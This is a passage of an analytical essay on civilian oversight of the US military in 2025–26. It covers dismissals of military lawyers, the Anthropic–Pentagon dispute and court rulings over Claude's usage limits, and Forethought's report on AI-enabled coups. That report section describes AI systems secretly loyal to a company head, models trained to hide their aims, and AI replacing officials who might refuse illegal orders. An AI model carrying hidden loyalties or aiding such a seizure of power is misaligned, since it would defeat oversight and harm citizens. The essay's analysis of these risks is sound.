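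Reassignment hardly shows in the figures armed forces usually publish. A judge advocate hearing immigration cases still counts as a judge advocate, so the Air Force and Navy could report more uniformed lawyers in a year when hundreds had approval to work elsewhere. To detect reassignment, a legislator would have to ask what the lawyers were doing and for how long.

A post can fall vacant without anyone signing an order or giving a reason, and this leaves a committee no dismissed official to call as a witness. The civilian-harm programme lost its staff although the secretary had made no formal decision. In Feaver's terms, the chance of detection is low, and even after detection it is hard to say whom to punish. Vacancies also have innocent causes, such as the slow hiring that held back the same programme before 2025, and an official can always blame one of these causes.

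Congress does not always get a report by the deadline it sets. Lawmakers told the test office to report on its reorganisation within 60 days of the 2026 spending act passing, but the office had still not done so in May 2026. That instruction was in an explanatory statement accompanying the act, and Warren's request for a study of the judge advocates is similarly in a committee report rather than the bill.

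### Whether removing reviewers is itself civilian control

Hegseth's defenders can make a good argument that, in a democracy, a new government should be able to replace its predecessors' advisers if it thinks they were too cautious. Voters elected the president and the Senate confirmed the secretary, but nobody elected the lawyers and testers. CBS News' *Here are the military and civilian leaders who've been fired* reports that Hegseth made this point to Fox News about General Charles Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, whom President Trump fired in February 2025. Hegseth said that a president should be able to pick his adviser. Feaver's principle that civilians have a right to be wrong supports him. Officials who can never lose their posts may also come to serve the interests of their own profession and answer to nobody outside it.

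Dismissing an adviser, even unwisely, is not in itself an attack on democratic control. CBS counts at least 20 senior military and civilian leaders who have left under Hegseth. Before he resigned, Army Secretary Dan Driscoll reportedly worried that they included many of the generals preparing the Army for new kinds of warfare. Losing those generals would make the Army less competent, and voters can hold the president responsible for that. Filling the posts with people chosen for personal loyalty would be more dangerous.

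The argument that the secretary may choose his own advisers is much weaker for work that Congress has ordered by statute, because voters elected Congress too, and the Constitution gives it the power to make rules for the armed forces. The law requires the secretary to have a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, even if he wants a different person to head it. He may nominate new members to the Military Justice Review Panel when terms expire, but the law set those terms at eight years and obliged his department to provide staff. When the department ended the service of all 13 members, it went beyond the right to choose one's own advisers, because it also removed people whom congressional leaders and the Chief Justice had chosen.

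The department knew it should ask Congress to repeal the section of law that requires the centre, and it did so on 29 May 2025. If Congress had agreed, closing the centre would have been a clear example of democratic control. But officials had been leaving and work had been stopping since the spring, and the requirement was still law when the inspector general reported a year later.

Statute also bars the secretary from reducing the overall civilian workforce without an appropriate analysis of the effects. Air Force Times' *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds* reports that GAO found no plan for such an analysis after the department had eliminated about 78,000 positions in 2025. The legal protection for the test office is less clear. Hegseth ordered the office to drop only functions that were redundant or that the law did not require, and its formal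 mandate does not explicitly cover the middle tier of acquisition. GAO has asked Congress to consider whether the mandate should cover it. Until Congress acts, the secretary can shrink the office's work on that tier without clearly breaking a statute.

The reviewers who deal most directly with AI have the least legal protection. The Responsible AI Division carries out a strategy that the department wrote itself and teaches tenets that the department issued in a memo. By contrast, one statute protects the advice of judge advocates, and another requires the civilian-harm centre to exist. Nothing in the public record suggests that Hegseth would break a law by leaving the division's seven vacant posts unfilled or by removing the staff from the other three.

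## AI companies and their engineers as overseers

The secretary of defense can dismiss or reassign the Pentagon's own lawyers and testers, but not the engineers at an AI company, who also know their model better than anyone in the department does. In early 2026 Anthropic used that position to refuse two military uses of its model, Claude. The government responded by trying to cut the company off from every federal agency and defense contractor.

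### The two uses Anthropic refused

US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The fullest record of what followed is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The defence department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the two made an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic's terms of use for the department were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but they always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

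In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, one of the department's own platforms. The department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave different reasons for the two limits. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to carry out lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do. That is an engineer's judgment about a product, and it might not hold for a better model. On surveillance, he worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The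 second worry is about whether the law is adequate, which legislatures normally decide.

Anthropic and the department disagree about how closely the company wanted to be involved in operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, declared in court that on 4 December 2025 Anthropic's leaders described a procedure for exceptions, in which the department would have to call the company in real time to ask for one. Michael called this an "approval role in the operational decision chain". The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operational decisions beyond its usage policy, and Anthropic denies ever believing that a private company should take part in such decisions. If Michael's account is accurate, a company executive would have been in the loop for those uses, and a commander under attack might not have had time to call.

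### The ultimatum and the ban

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an Anthropic executive, whose account is undisputed, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would either designate the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

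Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. In his statement, Anthropic accepted that the department makes military decisions, but said that in a few cases AI can undermine democratic values. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could do any business with the company. The war with Iran, which Claude had helped to prepare, began the following day.

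In a four-page memo dated 2 March, Michael gave the government's reasons. He described Claude as a "black box" in the hands of a hostile company that might disable or alter it during a war, and complained that Anthropic had become hostile in the press. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here." It is hard to believe he expected sabotage from a company he was close to signing with.

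### What a supplier can control, and what it can see

A company can influence military use of its model through the contract, refusals trained into the model, filters that run alongside it, updates, cutting off access, and its staff. How many of these it keeps after delivery depends largely on who runs the computers. The table compares the court's findings on Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security users, with OpenAI's published description of its agreement.

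| Means of control | Anthropic's Claude Gov | OpenAI's classified deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Usage terms | Two prohibited uses, enforceable only by contract | "All lawful purposes", with limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons |
| Training | Fixed once the model is deployed | The company promises only safety-trained models |
| Filters and monitoring | Records risk scores that Anthropic can't see, and can't block anything | The company runs and updates its own classifiers |
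| Updates | The department and cloud providers test each new model before approving it | The company keeps "full discretion" over its safety software |
| Access | Anthropic can't see prompts, or alter or shut down the model | Cloud only, and the company could end the contract after a breach |
| Staff | Respond to the department's feedback and requests | Cleared engineers help users, with cleared safety researchers "in the loop" |

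The court found that Anthropic could not have switched Claude off in the middle of a war, which contradicts the most alarming part of Michael's memo. The findings also show how little the company could oversee. If an analyst had used Claude to track Americans, Anthropic would have seen neither the prompt nor the risk score. It would have had to rely on a leak or a contractor to find out.

Just asking how its product was being used seems to have counted against Anthropic once. An Anthropic executive, whom the government hasn't named, asked a military software vendor about the use of Claude in an operation, and Michael took this as questioning whether the use was proper. The record does not show what the executive was worried about, and Amodei told the department before the ban that the company had no objection.

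Refusals trained into the model don't require the supplier to see how it is used, but they can obstruct legitimate work. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic then worked with the agency to fix the problem. Such mistakes are hard to avoid when prohibited prompts are rare. Suppose that one prompt in 10,000 is for a prohibited use, and that a filter stops 90% of those but also 0.1% of legitimate prompts. Out of a million prompts, it stops 90 prohibited ones and about 1,000 legitimate ones, so about eleven out of twelve refusals are mistakes. An officer whose work is interrupted will soon regard the filter as an obstacle, even though it stops most prohibited prompts.

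### OpenAI's staff "in the loop"

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day of Trump's order. According to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*, State Department official Jeremy Lewin said OpenAI and xAI had accepted the same compromise that Anthropic rejected. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the administration's name for the Pentagon, OpenAI claims stronger safeguards than any earlier classified deployment, including Anthropic's.

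Under the contract, the system may not direct autonomous weapons on its own wherever a law, a regulation or the department's own policy "requires human control". This may not prohibit much, because US policy does not require a human in the loop. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood in February, so a later change could not loosen the limits. In the published wording, the requirement to test autonomous systems cites the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 by date, but the clause on human control has no date. If the Pentagon changes the directive, a court might apply either the old version or the new one to that clause.

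OpenAI also argues that its models cannot power fully autonomous weapons because such weapons would need a model on the device, and it provides its models only through the cloud. This may be an obstacle for a drone whose radio link the enemy is jamming, but a targeting cell works on networked computers and can still use a cloud model for decision support, such as ranking targets.

OpenAI strengthened the contract's limits on surveillance three days after signing. The department agreed not to deliberately track or monitor Americans, including with personal data bought from companies, and confirmed that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement. OpenAI got in writing much of what Anthropic had wanted on this point, though the new wording covers only intentional surveillance.

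OpenAI's account is least specific about people. Cleared engineers will help the government use the system, and cleared safety and alignment researchers will be "in the loop". OpenAI says they will help to improve the systems over time and provide "additional assurance", but doesn't claim that they will approve each action. It also doesn't say how many there will be, whether they can read prompts or stop a use, or whom they would tell if they saw a breach.

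OpenAI's security-cleared researchers might well be the most competent overseers in the chain, since they know how the model fails and could learn how soldiers use it. But their independence is doubtful, because OpenAI pays them and wants to keep the government as a customer, and the government can revoke their clearances. Their accountability to the public is even weaker. A researcher who finds a breach of the contract can tell OpenAI, which can end it, but the published agreement doesn't provide for anyone to tell Congress. Secrecy laws would stop the researcher from describing a classified operation in public.

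Employees have been freer to discuss military AI in principle than to discuss any particular operation. Staff from OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. They could do so because the government had punished Anthropic publicly over contract terms that newspapers had already described.

### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two statutes that define a supply chain risk differently. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California temporarily blocked the government's measures later that month. Her order described a dispute over whether the department or a private company should decide which functions are safe for its AI tools.

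On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models, and was arguing instead that it could no longer trust the company. Lin accepted that the department could buy AI from whomever it liked. But she found that it had punished Anthropic for criticising the government, which violates the First Amendment, and had denied the company a fair process beforehand. The statute in her case concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and she held that Anthropic was not an adversary. The statute also gave Hegseth no power to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with the company.

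The D.C. Circuit, by contrast, ruled against Anthropic by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) on 25 September. The second statute covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that training a model to refuse tasks is such manipulation. Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but thought them irrelevant. They also rejected the free speech claim because, in their view, the department had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Anthropic was not a supply chain risk under this statute either.

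Both rulings can be right about the technology. Anthropic can't access or alter a deployed model, as Lin found, but it trains the next one. The department could reasonably want to know what that model will refuse to do. Testing would show part of this, and the department already tests each new version before approving it.

If training a model to refuse is manipulation, as the majority reads the statute, a secretary could also use the statute against other suppliers whose models refuse something the military wants. Leading AI companies commonly train their models to refuse some requests, and OpenAI has promised to keep its safeguards on in classified work. The secretary would still have to determine in writing that the exclusion was necessary and that no milder measure was reasonably available. At the hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer argued that simply not buying Claude was an obvious milder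 measure, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

For now, the Pentagon may remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in Pentagon work, but other federal agencies may use it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Varona (2026), in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, reported Anthropic's argument that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reported that the government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no legal questions of broad importance. The court had not decided by 20 November.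 Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects it to grant the rehearing, because it has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. Axios, in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), expected the government to appeal against Lin's decision too.

### The June memorandum

The presidential memorandum of 5 June, which also ordered the update of Directive 3000.09, turned the Pentagon's position into policy for all national security agencies. It requires them to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company has the ability to "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system that people depend on for their missions. The requirement is qualified by the words "without Federal Government knowledge and approval", which could apply to the whole list or only to modification.

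Agencies must, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that show a pattern of conduct inconsistent with the policy. They may grant exceptions of up to a year and must report them to two of the president's assistants. The memorandum does not require them to report the exceptions to Congress.

A ban on remote kill switches is reasonable. No army should depend on software that a supplier can turn off during a battle, whether out of conscience, for money or because a hacker has taken over the supplier's account. Claude Gov, as the California court described it, already met that standard. OpenAI's arrangement is harder to reconcile with the memorandum, because a company that runs the model in a cloud and updates its own filters has some ability to prevent use. The arrangement may be allowed if the government approved it when signing the contract and the words about approval cover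 the whole list. The memorandum also doesn't settle whether a refusal trained into a model counts as preventing use.

In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, two former officials assess the memorandum for the Council on Foreign Relations. Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, thinks it gives the government control of deployed systems but leaves open who has the authority to decide what those systems may lawfully do. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official and a co-author of the West Point experiment, sees more continuity with President Biden's policy than the White House admits. He welcomes the emphasis on commanders' responsibility but doubts that people will trust this administration to apply it. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy campaign group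 EPIC, is harsher and describes the memorandum's references to constitutional rights as lip service.

### Technology executives in uniform

The Pentagon was bringing executives from some technology companies into the Army while telling another company to stay out of military decisions. In June 2025 the Army created Detachment 201, also called the Executive Innovation Corps, and commissioned four people as lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve: Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir; Andrew Bosworth, chief technology officer of Meta; Kevin Weil, then chief product officer of OpenAI; and Bob McGrew, a former chief research officer of OpenAI who was advising the start-up Thinking Machines Lab.

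The Army recruited the four by invitation through direct commissioning, which it also uses for doctors, lawyers and chaplains. Most officers take more than 15 years to reach lieutenant colonel, the highest reserve rank a president can grant without the Senate's consent. Senators therefore had no vote on the appointments and no occasion to question the four about their employers.

They serve part-time, reportedly about 120 hours a year. The Army described them as senior advisers who would work on specific projects and help it adopt technology faster. They don't approve targets or test weapons, so they are more advisers on adoption than overseers. Their advice could still affect the tools overseers use, for instance if they recommend software that shows an analyst its confidence level but not its sources.

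When the Army launched the unit, press accounts said that the four could not share information with their companies or work on projects that might benefit them financially. A criminal conflict-of-interest statute also bars federal officials, including reservists on duty, from taking part in particular matters that affect their own finances or their employer's, though officials can waive it in some cases. Under the statute, Sankar would plainly have to stay out of a decision on Palantir's software. The statute is less effective for broad policy, which generally isn't a "particular matter". An adviser who persuades the Army to buy more commercial AI may help his employer without discussing the company.

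OpenAI won a contract worth up to $200 million within days of the ceremony, and Palantir reached an agreement with the Army worth up to $10 billion that August. There is no public evidence that any of the four influenced these awards, and Palantir had worked for the Army for years. But the public can't see what advice the four gave, so it has to rely on the Army's assurance that the separation works.

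The memorandum of June 2026 goes further, giving officials 120 days, until early October, to start building a national reserve of AI experts from outside government. It sets no rules for choosing the members or handling their conflicts of interest.

### The case for the state's authority

The government claims that a state must be able to decide how to use its armed forces without a supplier's permission, a principle one could call decision sovereignty. Voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive. Hegseth made this point when he wrote that "unelected tech executives" would not determine the destiny of the armed forces. In Feaver's terms, elected civilians have a right to be wrong, and a contractor has no better claim to overrule them than a general does.

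Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, takes a moderate position for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with the Trump administration. He agrees with Judge Lin that national security must not end judicial review, and that a company may criticise the government or decline its business. He objects to a company supplying an essential system while reserving control over lawful military uses of it, because commanders can't plan around a tool that may refuse.

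The government's dependence on AI companies makes this argument stronger. Nguyen writes that the government is one of the technology's biggest buyers, but that it did not design the models, could not build its own equivalent and would struggle to do without them. A company in that position could use its power for worse reasons than Anthropic's. In 2022 Elon Musk declined a Ukrainian request to activate his Starlink satellite service near Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. He said he did not want SpaceX to be complicit in a major escalation. That may have been wise, but one businessman made the decision for a country at war. People who support a company veto because they like Anthropic's two limits would also be giving one to other companies.

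Still, Anthropic, unlike Musk, had written down its limits in advance, and the department had worked under them for some time without calling them a security risk. A commander could plan around a known limit by using another system. The sovereignty argument therefore applies much better to a supplier that wants to approve individual operations, as Michael accuses Anthropic of doing, than to one that won't sell its product for a stated purpose.

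### The company as an outside check

An "all lawful uses" standard is only as strict as the people who decide what is lawful. Inside the Pentagon, those people work for a secretary who has dismissed top military lawyers. Courts rarely see classified operations, and Congress often hears about them late. A company that refuses a use is outside this chain of command and can go to court in its own name, as Anthropic did, whereas an officer who objects may only be able to resign or face discipline.

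If the department had responded to Anthropic's refusal only by ending the contract, the company would have lost an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that it instead risked cancellations worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Most suppliers are smaller and could not survive such losses. Those that watched the dispute have learned how much an objection may cost them, even if Anthropic eventually wins.

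Competition weakens the check further. In a launch centre one officer's refusal is enough to stop that crew, but a government that wants an AI system needs only one willing supplier. If each of *k* suppliers would independently refuse a use with probability *r*, the chance that all of them refuse is

$$P(\text{blocked}) = r^k$$

If *r* is one half, a single supplier blocks the use half the time, but four suppliers all refuse, and so block it, only about 6% of the time. That figure would be higher if the companies shared the same principles, because their decisions would not be independent. OpenAI wrote in February that several leading labs generally shared its limits, but the department found at least two that would sign. The June memorandum directs agencies to bring in advanced models from several vendors quickly, which protects the armed forces from depending on one company but makes each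 company's refusal matter less.

A refusal can still delay a use of AI and bring it to public attention. Nguyen wants Congress to put the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance and the revised rules on autonomous weapons into law, so that neither a company nor the executive sets these limits alone. The dispute at least gave legislators a reason to ask questions. The supply chain statute required Hegseth to notify congressional committees when he excluded Anthropic. He did, but the court noted that his letters did not describe any milder measures he had considered. The statute does not require anyone to notify the committees when a company gives up a limit it used to insist on.

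## AI-enabled coups and the loss of soldiers who can refuse

A government can look for another supplier if one refuses to help, but a leader who wants to seize power illegally needs many soldiers and officials to go along with him, and he can't replace them all quickly. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could replace those soldiers and officials. Forethought is a research group that studies how society should prepare for AI more capable than people.

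### How a coup could do without soldiers

Even dictators depend on soldiers to turn out, civil servants to carry out instructions, and workers to keep the economy running. In established democracies, soldiers rarely attempt coups because they are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to be loyal too. Forethought argues that this protection would disappear if robots and drones fully replaced soldiers. A plotter would not need to automate the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening.

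The danger then depends on whom the machines obey, and it can arise even if nobody is planning a coup when the army buys them. Suppose a country in a crisis rushes to buy robot soldiers. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, insists that they obey him. Engineers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority when the two conflict. Later he gives an illegal order, and the robots carry it out.

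The machines could also be secretly loyal to someone. Forethought thinks the most likely culprit is the head of a leading AI company that has handed most of its research to AI. He could order those systems to build a hidden loyalty to him into the next generation, which would pass it to the one after. By the time an army tested its new robots, the systems that designed them might have been secretly loyal to him for years. When Forethought's report came out in April 2025, researchers could already train models to hide their aims, but this deception was basic and easy to detect.

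Finally, a few people might have far better AI than everyone else. Training costs are rising, so fewer organisations can compete, and a company whose AI does its research could pull further ahead. Its executives might reserve the most dangerous capabilities for themselves and a few staff. They could then hack into an army's robots or secretly build their own. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a government tries to break up a company that has become too powerful, and the company's chief executive has his factories make thousands of tiny drones to attack officials.

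All of these scenarios assume AI much more capable than the systems of April 2025, and the first two routes also assume that armed forces or governments deploy it widely. The scenarios are plausible but hypothetical, since nobody has yet staged such a coup. Forethought also describes a route that needs no robots, in which an elected leader replaces civil servants with AI that never refuses or leaks, then uses it to watch opponents and enforce laws selectively against them. This route seems the most likely to come first, because the AI would only need to do office work. In *Understanding Current Threats to Democracy*, the Georgetown law professor Rosa Brooks (2025) likewise argues that technology has created new means of coercion outside the armed forces, and that a narrow focus on soldiers hides the risk.

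### The arithmetic of refusal

Suppose that *n* people must help to carry out an illegal order, and that each would refuse with probability *p*, whatever the others do. The chance that at least one refuses is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^n$$

If *p* is one in a thousand, the chance is about 86% for 2,000 people, roughly the size of the 2003 targeting cell, and about 2% for 20, roughly the size of the Maven cell that reportedly matched its performance.

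| Chance that each person refuses | 20 people | 200 people | 2,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 2% | 18% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 18% | 86% |
| 1 in 100 | 18% | 87% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 10 | 88% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

When *p* is small, the chance that at least one person refuses depends almost entirely on *n* multiplied by *p*. A leader who promotes people for loyalty until each is ten times less likely to refuse gets the same benefit as one who cuts the staff by nine-tenths. If he does both, the chance of a refusal falls from 86% with 2,000 people to 2% with 200. Twenty people who would each refuse one time in ten are a slightly better safeguard than 2,000 who would each refuse one time in a thousand.

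Nobody has measured *p* for a coup. It must depend on the order, since a soldier is more likely to refuse to fire on a parliament than to refuse to guard a crossroads. A competent plotter would divide up the work so that most people only had to do things like guard crossroads.

The formula also assumes that people decide independently, but in a coup they watch one another. Suppose that half the time everyone hears that the coup has already succeeded, and nobody refuses. The rest of the time each person has a 2 in 1,000 chance of refusing, so the average is still 1 in 1,000. The chance of at least one refusal among 2,000 people falls from 86% to 49%. Forethought worries about this kind of pressure. If most officers took advice from the same AI system, a hacker could make it tell all of them at once that the rest of the army supported the coup.

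One refusal may also achieve nothing. The Air Force removed Major Hering from missile training and carried on without him. If stopping a coup takes at least five refusals among 2,000 people, the chance of stopping it is about 5%, compared with 86% if one is enough. But refusals can spread, and one person who warns a legislator or a journalist may do more to stop a coup than five who quietly stay at home.

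Armies have good reason not to let one refusal stop an operation. If each of 2,000 people had a one-in-a-thousand chance of refusing a lawful order, from fear or a misunderstanding, at least one would refuse 86% of the time. A democracy needs soldiers who rarely refuse lawful orders and often refuse unlawful ones. Selecting soldiers for loyalty to a leader makes both kinds of refusal less common.

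### What coup-proofing does to an army

Rulers were reducing *p* long before AI. Political scientists use the term coup-proofing for measures that stop a ruler's own armed forces from overthrowing him. He may promote officers for loyalty, move commanders before they gain a following, or create parallel forces, such as a presidential guard, to fight the army if it rebels.

These measures often make the army worse at fighting. A ruler who has to choose between a skilled general and a loyal one will prefer the loyal one if

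$$L\,(c_s - c_l) > V\,(w_s - w_l)$$

where *L* is how much he values staying in power, *V* is how much he values winning the war, *c* is the chance that a general overthrows him, *w* is the chance that the general wins, and the subscripts stand for skilled and loyal. Suppose the skilled general has a 70% chance of winning and a 10% chance of overthrowing him, and the loyal one has a 50% chance of winning and a 1% chance of overthrowing him. The ruler will choose the loyal general if he values staying in power more than about 2.2 times as much as winning. If nobody expects a coup, *c* is close to zero for both generals, and he has no reason to give up the better one.

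Talmadge (2016), in *Different Threats, Different Militaries*, makes a similar argument about whole armies. She compares how they promote officers, train, arrange command and share information. She expects regimes with weak political institutions and a history of conflict with their officers to do all of these badly on purpose, even when they face a dangerous foreign enemy, because the skills that win battles are also useful in a coup. She argues that such regimes often hinder technical expertise, whereas James Quinlivan had argued earlier that they encourage it because expert officers understand how risky a coup is.

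She tested the theory by comparing North and South Vietnam between 1954 and 1975. She calls this a plausibility probe, a first check rather than a full test, and two countries can't establish a general rule. But the comparison is useful because political meddling alone does not explain how well an army is organised. North Vietnam's practices came very close to her model of an army built for conventional war, which Huntington's contrast between objective and subjective control would not have predicted. War on the Rocks offers Nazi Germany as another case. Hitler used fairly mild coup-proofing for most of his rule, and apart from several top posts, promotion in the German army depended largely on merit. A dictator can therefore control an army without ruining it.

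The best evidence on parallel forces comes from *Preventing Coups d'état* (De Bruin 2018), which combines data on security forces in many countries with 16 case studies. Coups were less likely to succeed against rulers who had such forces, mainly because some soldiers had a reason to resist. But attempts were no less common, and creating a new force raised the odds of an attempt in the following year. In *6+1 Questions* (De Bruin 2021), an interview about her book on 110 countries over fifty years, De Bruin adds that parallel forces make a coup attempt more likely to turn into civil war. She also says that the book covers traditional military coups in countries with weaker norms against them than the United States, and leaves out self-coups, in which a sitting leader illegally seizes more power.

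Paine points out in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* that soldiers can also fail a ruler without attempting a coup, by refusing to put down an uprising. A dictator regards this as disloyalty, just as he would a coup. In a democracy, the same refusal could protect citizens from a leader who had lost an election.

### Rotation for a democracy and for a ruler

Rotating commanders makes coups harder because a commander needs followers to carry one out. A general who leads the same division for ten years knows its officers well, and many of them may owe him their careers. If he has to leave after two years, he has less time to win them over. In laboratory games, players whose commanders could overthrow them were more likely to rotate those commanders or pick loyal ones than players who faced elections or could not lose office.

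A democracy has the same reason to stop generals from building personal followings. But rotation also separates an officer from the colleagues who might support her if she refused an illegal order. Rotation can protect either the constitution or the ruler, depending largely on who decides when officers move.

Suppose commanders in two armies serve two years on average. In the first, everyone moves on a fixed date. In the second, the president moves people at will, keeping obedient commanders for three years and removing those who object after one. Only the second army punishes objectors, but a legislature that asked only about average time in post would not see the difference. It would also need to ask who had left early and what they had said beforehand.

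US law contains a rule of the first kind. Cohn (2025), in *Trump’s Military Purge Spells Trouble for Democracy and Defense*, explains that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff serves a fixed term that deliberately spans presidential elections, because the chairman serves the state rather than one leader. A president may remove the chairman early, but none had done so before President Trump fired General Brown. Cohn also notes that the forces have traditionally promoted and moved people on a predictable schedule. This helps protect someone who objects, because people notice if she leaves early.

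Rulers who don't expect a military coup may still want to control where officers are posted. According to War on the Rocks, civilian officials in China usually remove leaders through formal party procedures, but are much more likely to succeed if senior officers are willing to support them. A leader who keeps moving those officers around may therefore protect himself from lawful removal as well as from a coup.

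Early removal can also be good for an army. In *Uniformed Conformity*, Frankel (2026) writes that General George Marshall remade the US officer corps around the start of the Second World War by removing officers no longer up to the job and promoting better ones. Frankel, a harsh critic of Defense Secretary Hegseth, argues that Hegseth is using the same method to get conformity. An outsider can tell these purposes apart only if someone records why each officer left.

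### Ideological selection in the US military

The political scientists Risa Brooks, De Bruin and McLauchlin concluded in *How Hegseth’s Ideological Transformation Has Damaged the U.S. Military* (November 2026) that Hegseth was selecting officers for their views. They write that he has fired or forced out dozens of officers, blocked many promotions and set off a brain drain. They argue that this damages morale and the unity that armies need to fight well. They are even more worried about the bond between the armed forces and the public, because service members may come to side with one part of society against the rest. De Bruin, who studies parallel forces, also commented on Forethought's report.

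Some of Brooks and colleagues' evidence comes from Hegseth. In September 2025 he told a gathering of generals and admirals that those whose hearts sank at his words should resign. A year later he said that 10% of the 800 or so then serving "no longer work here". Brooks and colleagues take this to mean that he fired or forced out about 80 people, but the 10% could include some who would have retired anyway. The Washington Post counted just over two dozen top officers dismissed, according to Axios' *Pentagon turmoil deepens as Hegseth consolidates control* (2026). Axios also cites a New York Times report that Hegseth had personally removed at least 45 officers from promotion lists in 2026.

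There is less public evidence about his reasons. An anonymous official told NPR (2026) that Hegseth was weeding out senior officers seen as ideologically incompatible. Other unnamed sources told MS NOW that his staff searched the internet for officers who had supported diversity programmes or encouraged Covid vaccination, according to The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete Hit With Explosive Leak as Knives Come Out*. They said that the officers could not see the results, and that Hegseth told staff to search by phone to avoid leaving a paper trail. In May, at a hearing of the personnel panel of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026), a senator complained that nobody had explained several abrupt removals despite repeated questions.

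The administration says it is restoring merit. In *Hegseth Says Promotions, Retention to be Based on Meritocracy, Not Quotas*, Pentagon writer David Vergun (2025) reports that Hegseth called promotion by quota instead of merit "toxic leadership" and said officers had become afraid to take risks because one mistake could end a career. He has a point about that fear, since missile officers at Malmstrom cheated partly because they believed one mistake could end their careers. Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, said in a statement quoted by The Daily Beast that all advancement is merit-based and that officers serve at the pleasure of the president and the secretary.

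Some of the administration's supporters see officers who resist an elected president as the real danger to democracy. The American Mind's *The Democrats’ Coup 2.0 Agenda Demands Accountability*, an opinion piece, accuses Trump's opponents of trying to turn the military against him. It criticises General Mark Milley, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs, for continuing to call Trump a dictator after his first term ended. The worry is legitimate in principle, because generals who decide which president to obey also threaten democracy. It would justify removing an officer who disobeyed a lawful order, but not denying promotion to one who carried out an earlier government's lawful vaccination policy. Cody Harnish, a defence lawyer and former judge advocate, told MS NOW that below the rank of one-star general, the secretary may remove names from promotion lists only on grounds such as being professionally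 unqualified.

Changes to training could have mixed effects. A memo of 9 November 2026 requires the war colleges, which educate senior officers, to base their ethics teaching on constitutional principles and officers' legal duties, according to The Post Millennial's *Hegseth orders military education overhaul targeting ‘ideological distractions’*. That could make graduates more willing to refuse an illegal order. The memo also ends lifetime tenure for newly hired faculty and moves civilian teaching posts towards renewable three-year contracts, so teachers who criticise the department may worry about renewal. In 2025 Hegseth also announced an end to anonymous complaints, which will deter some malicious complaints but also some from junior officers with good reason to fear their commanders.

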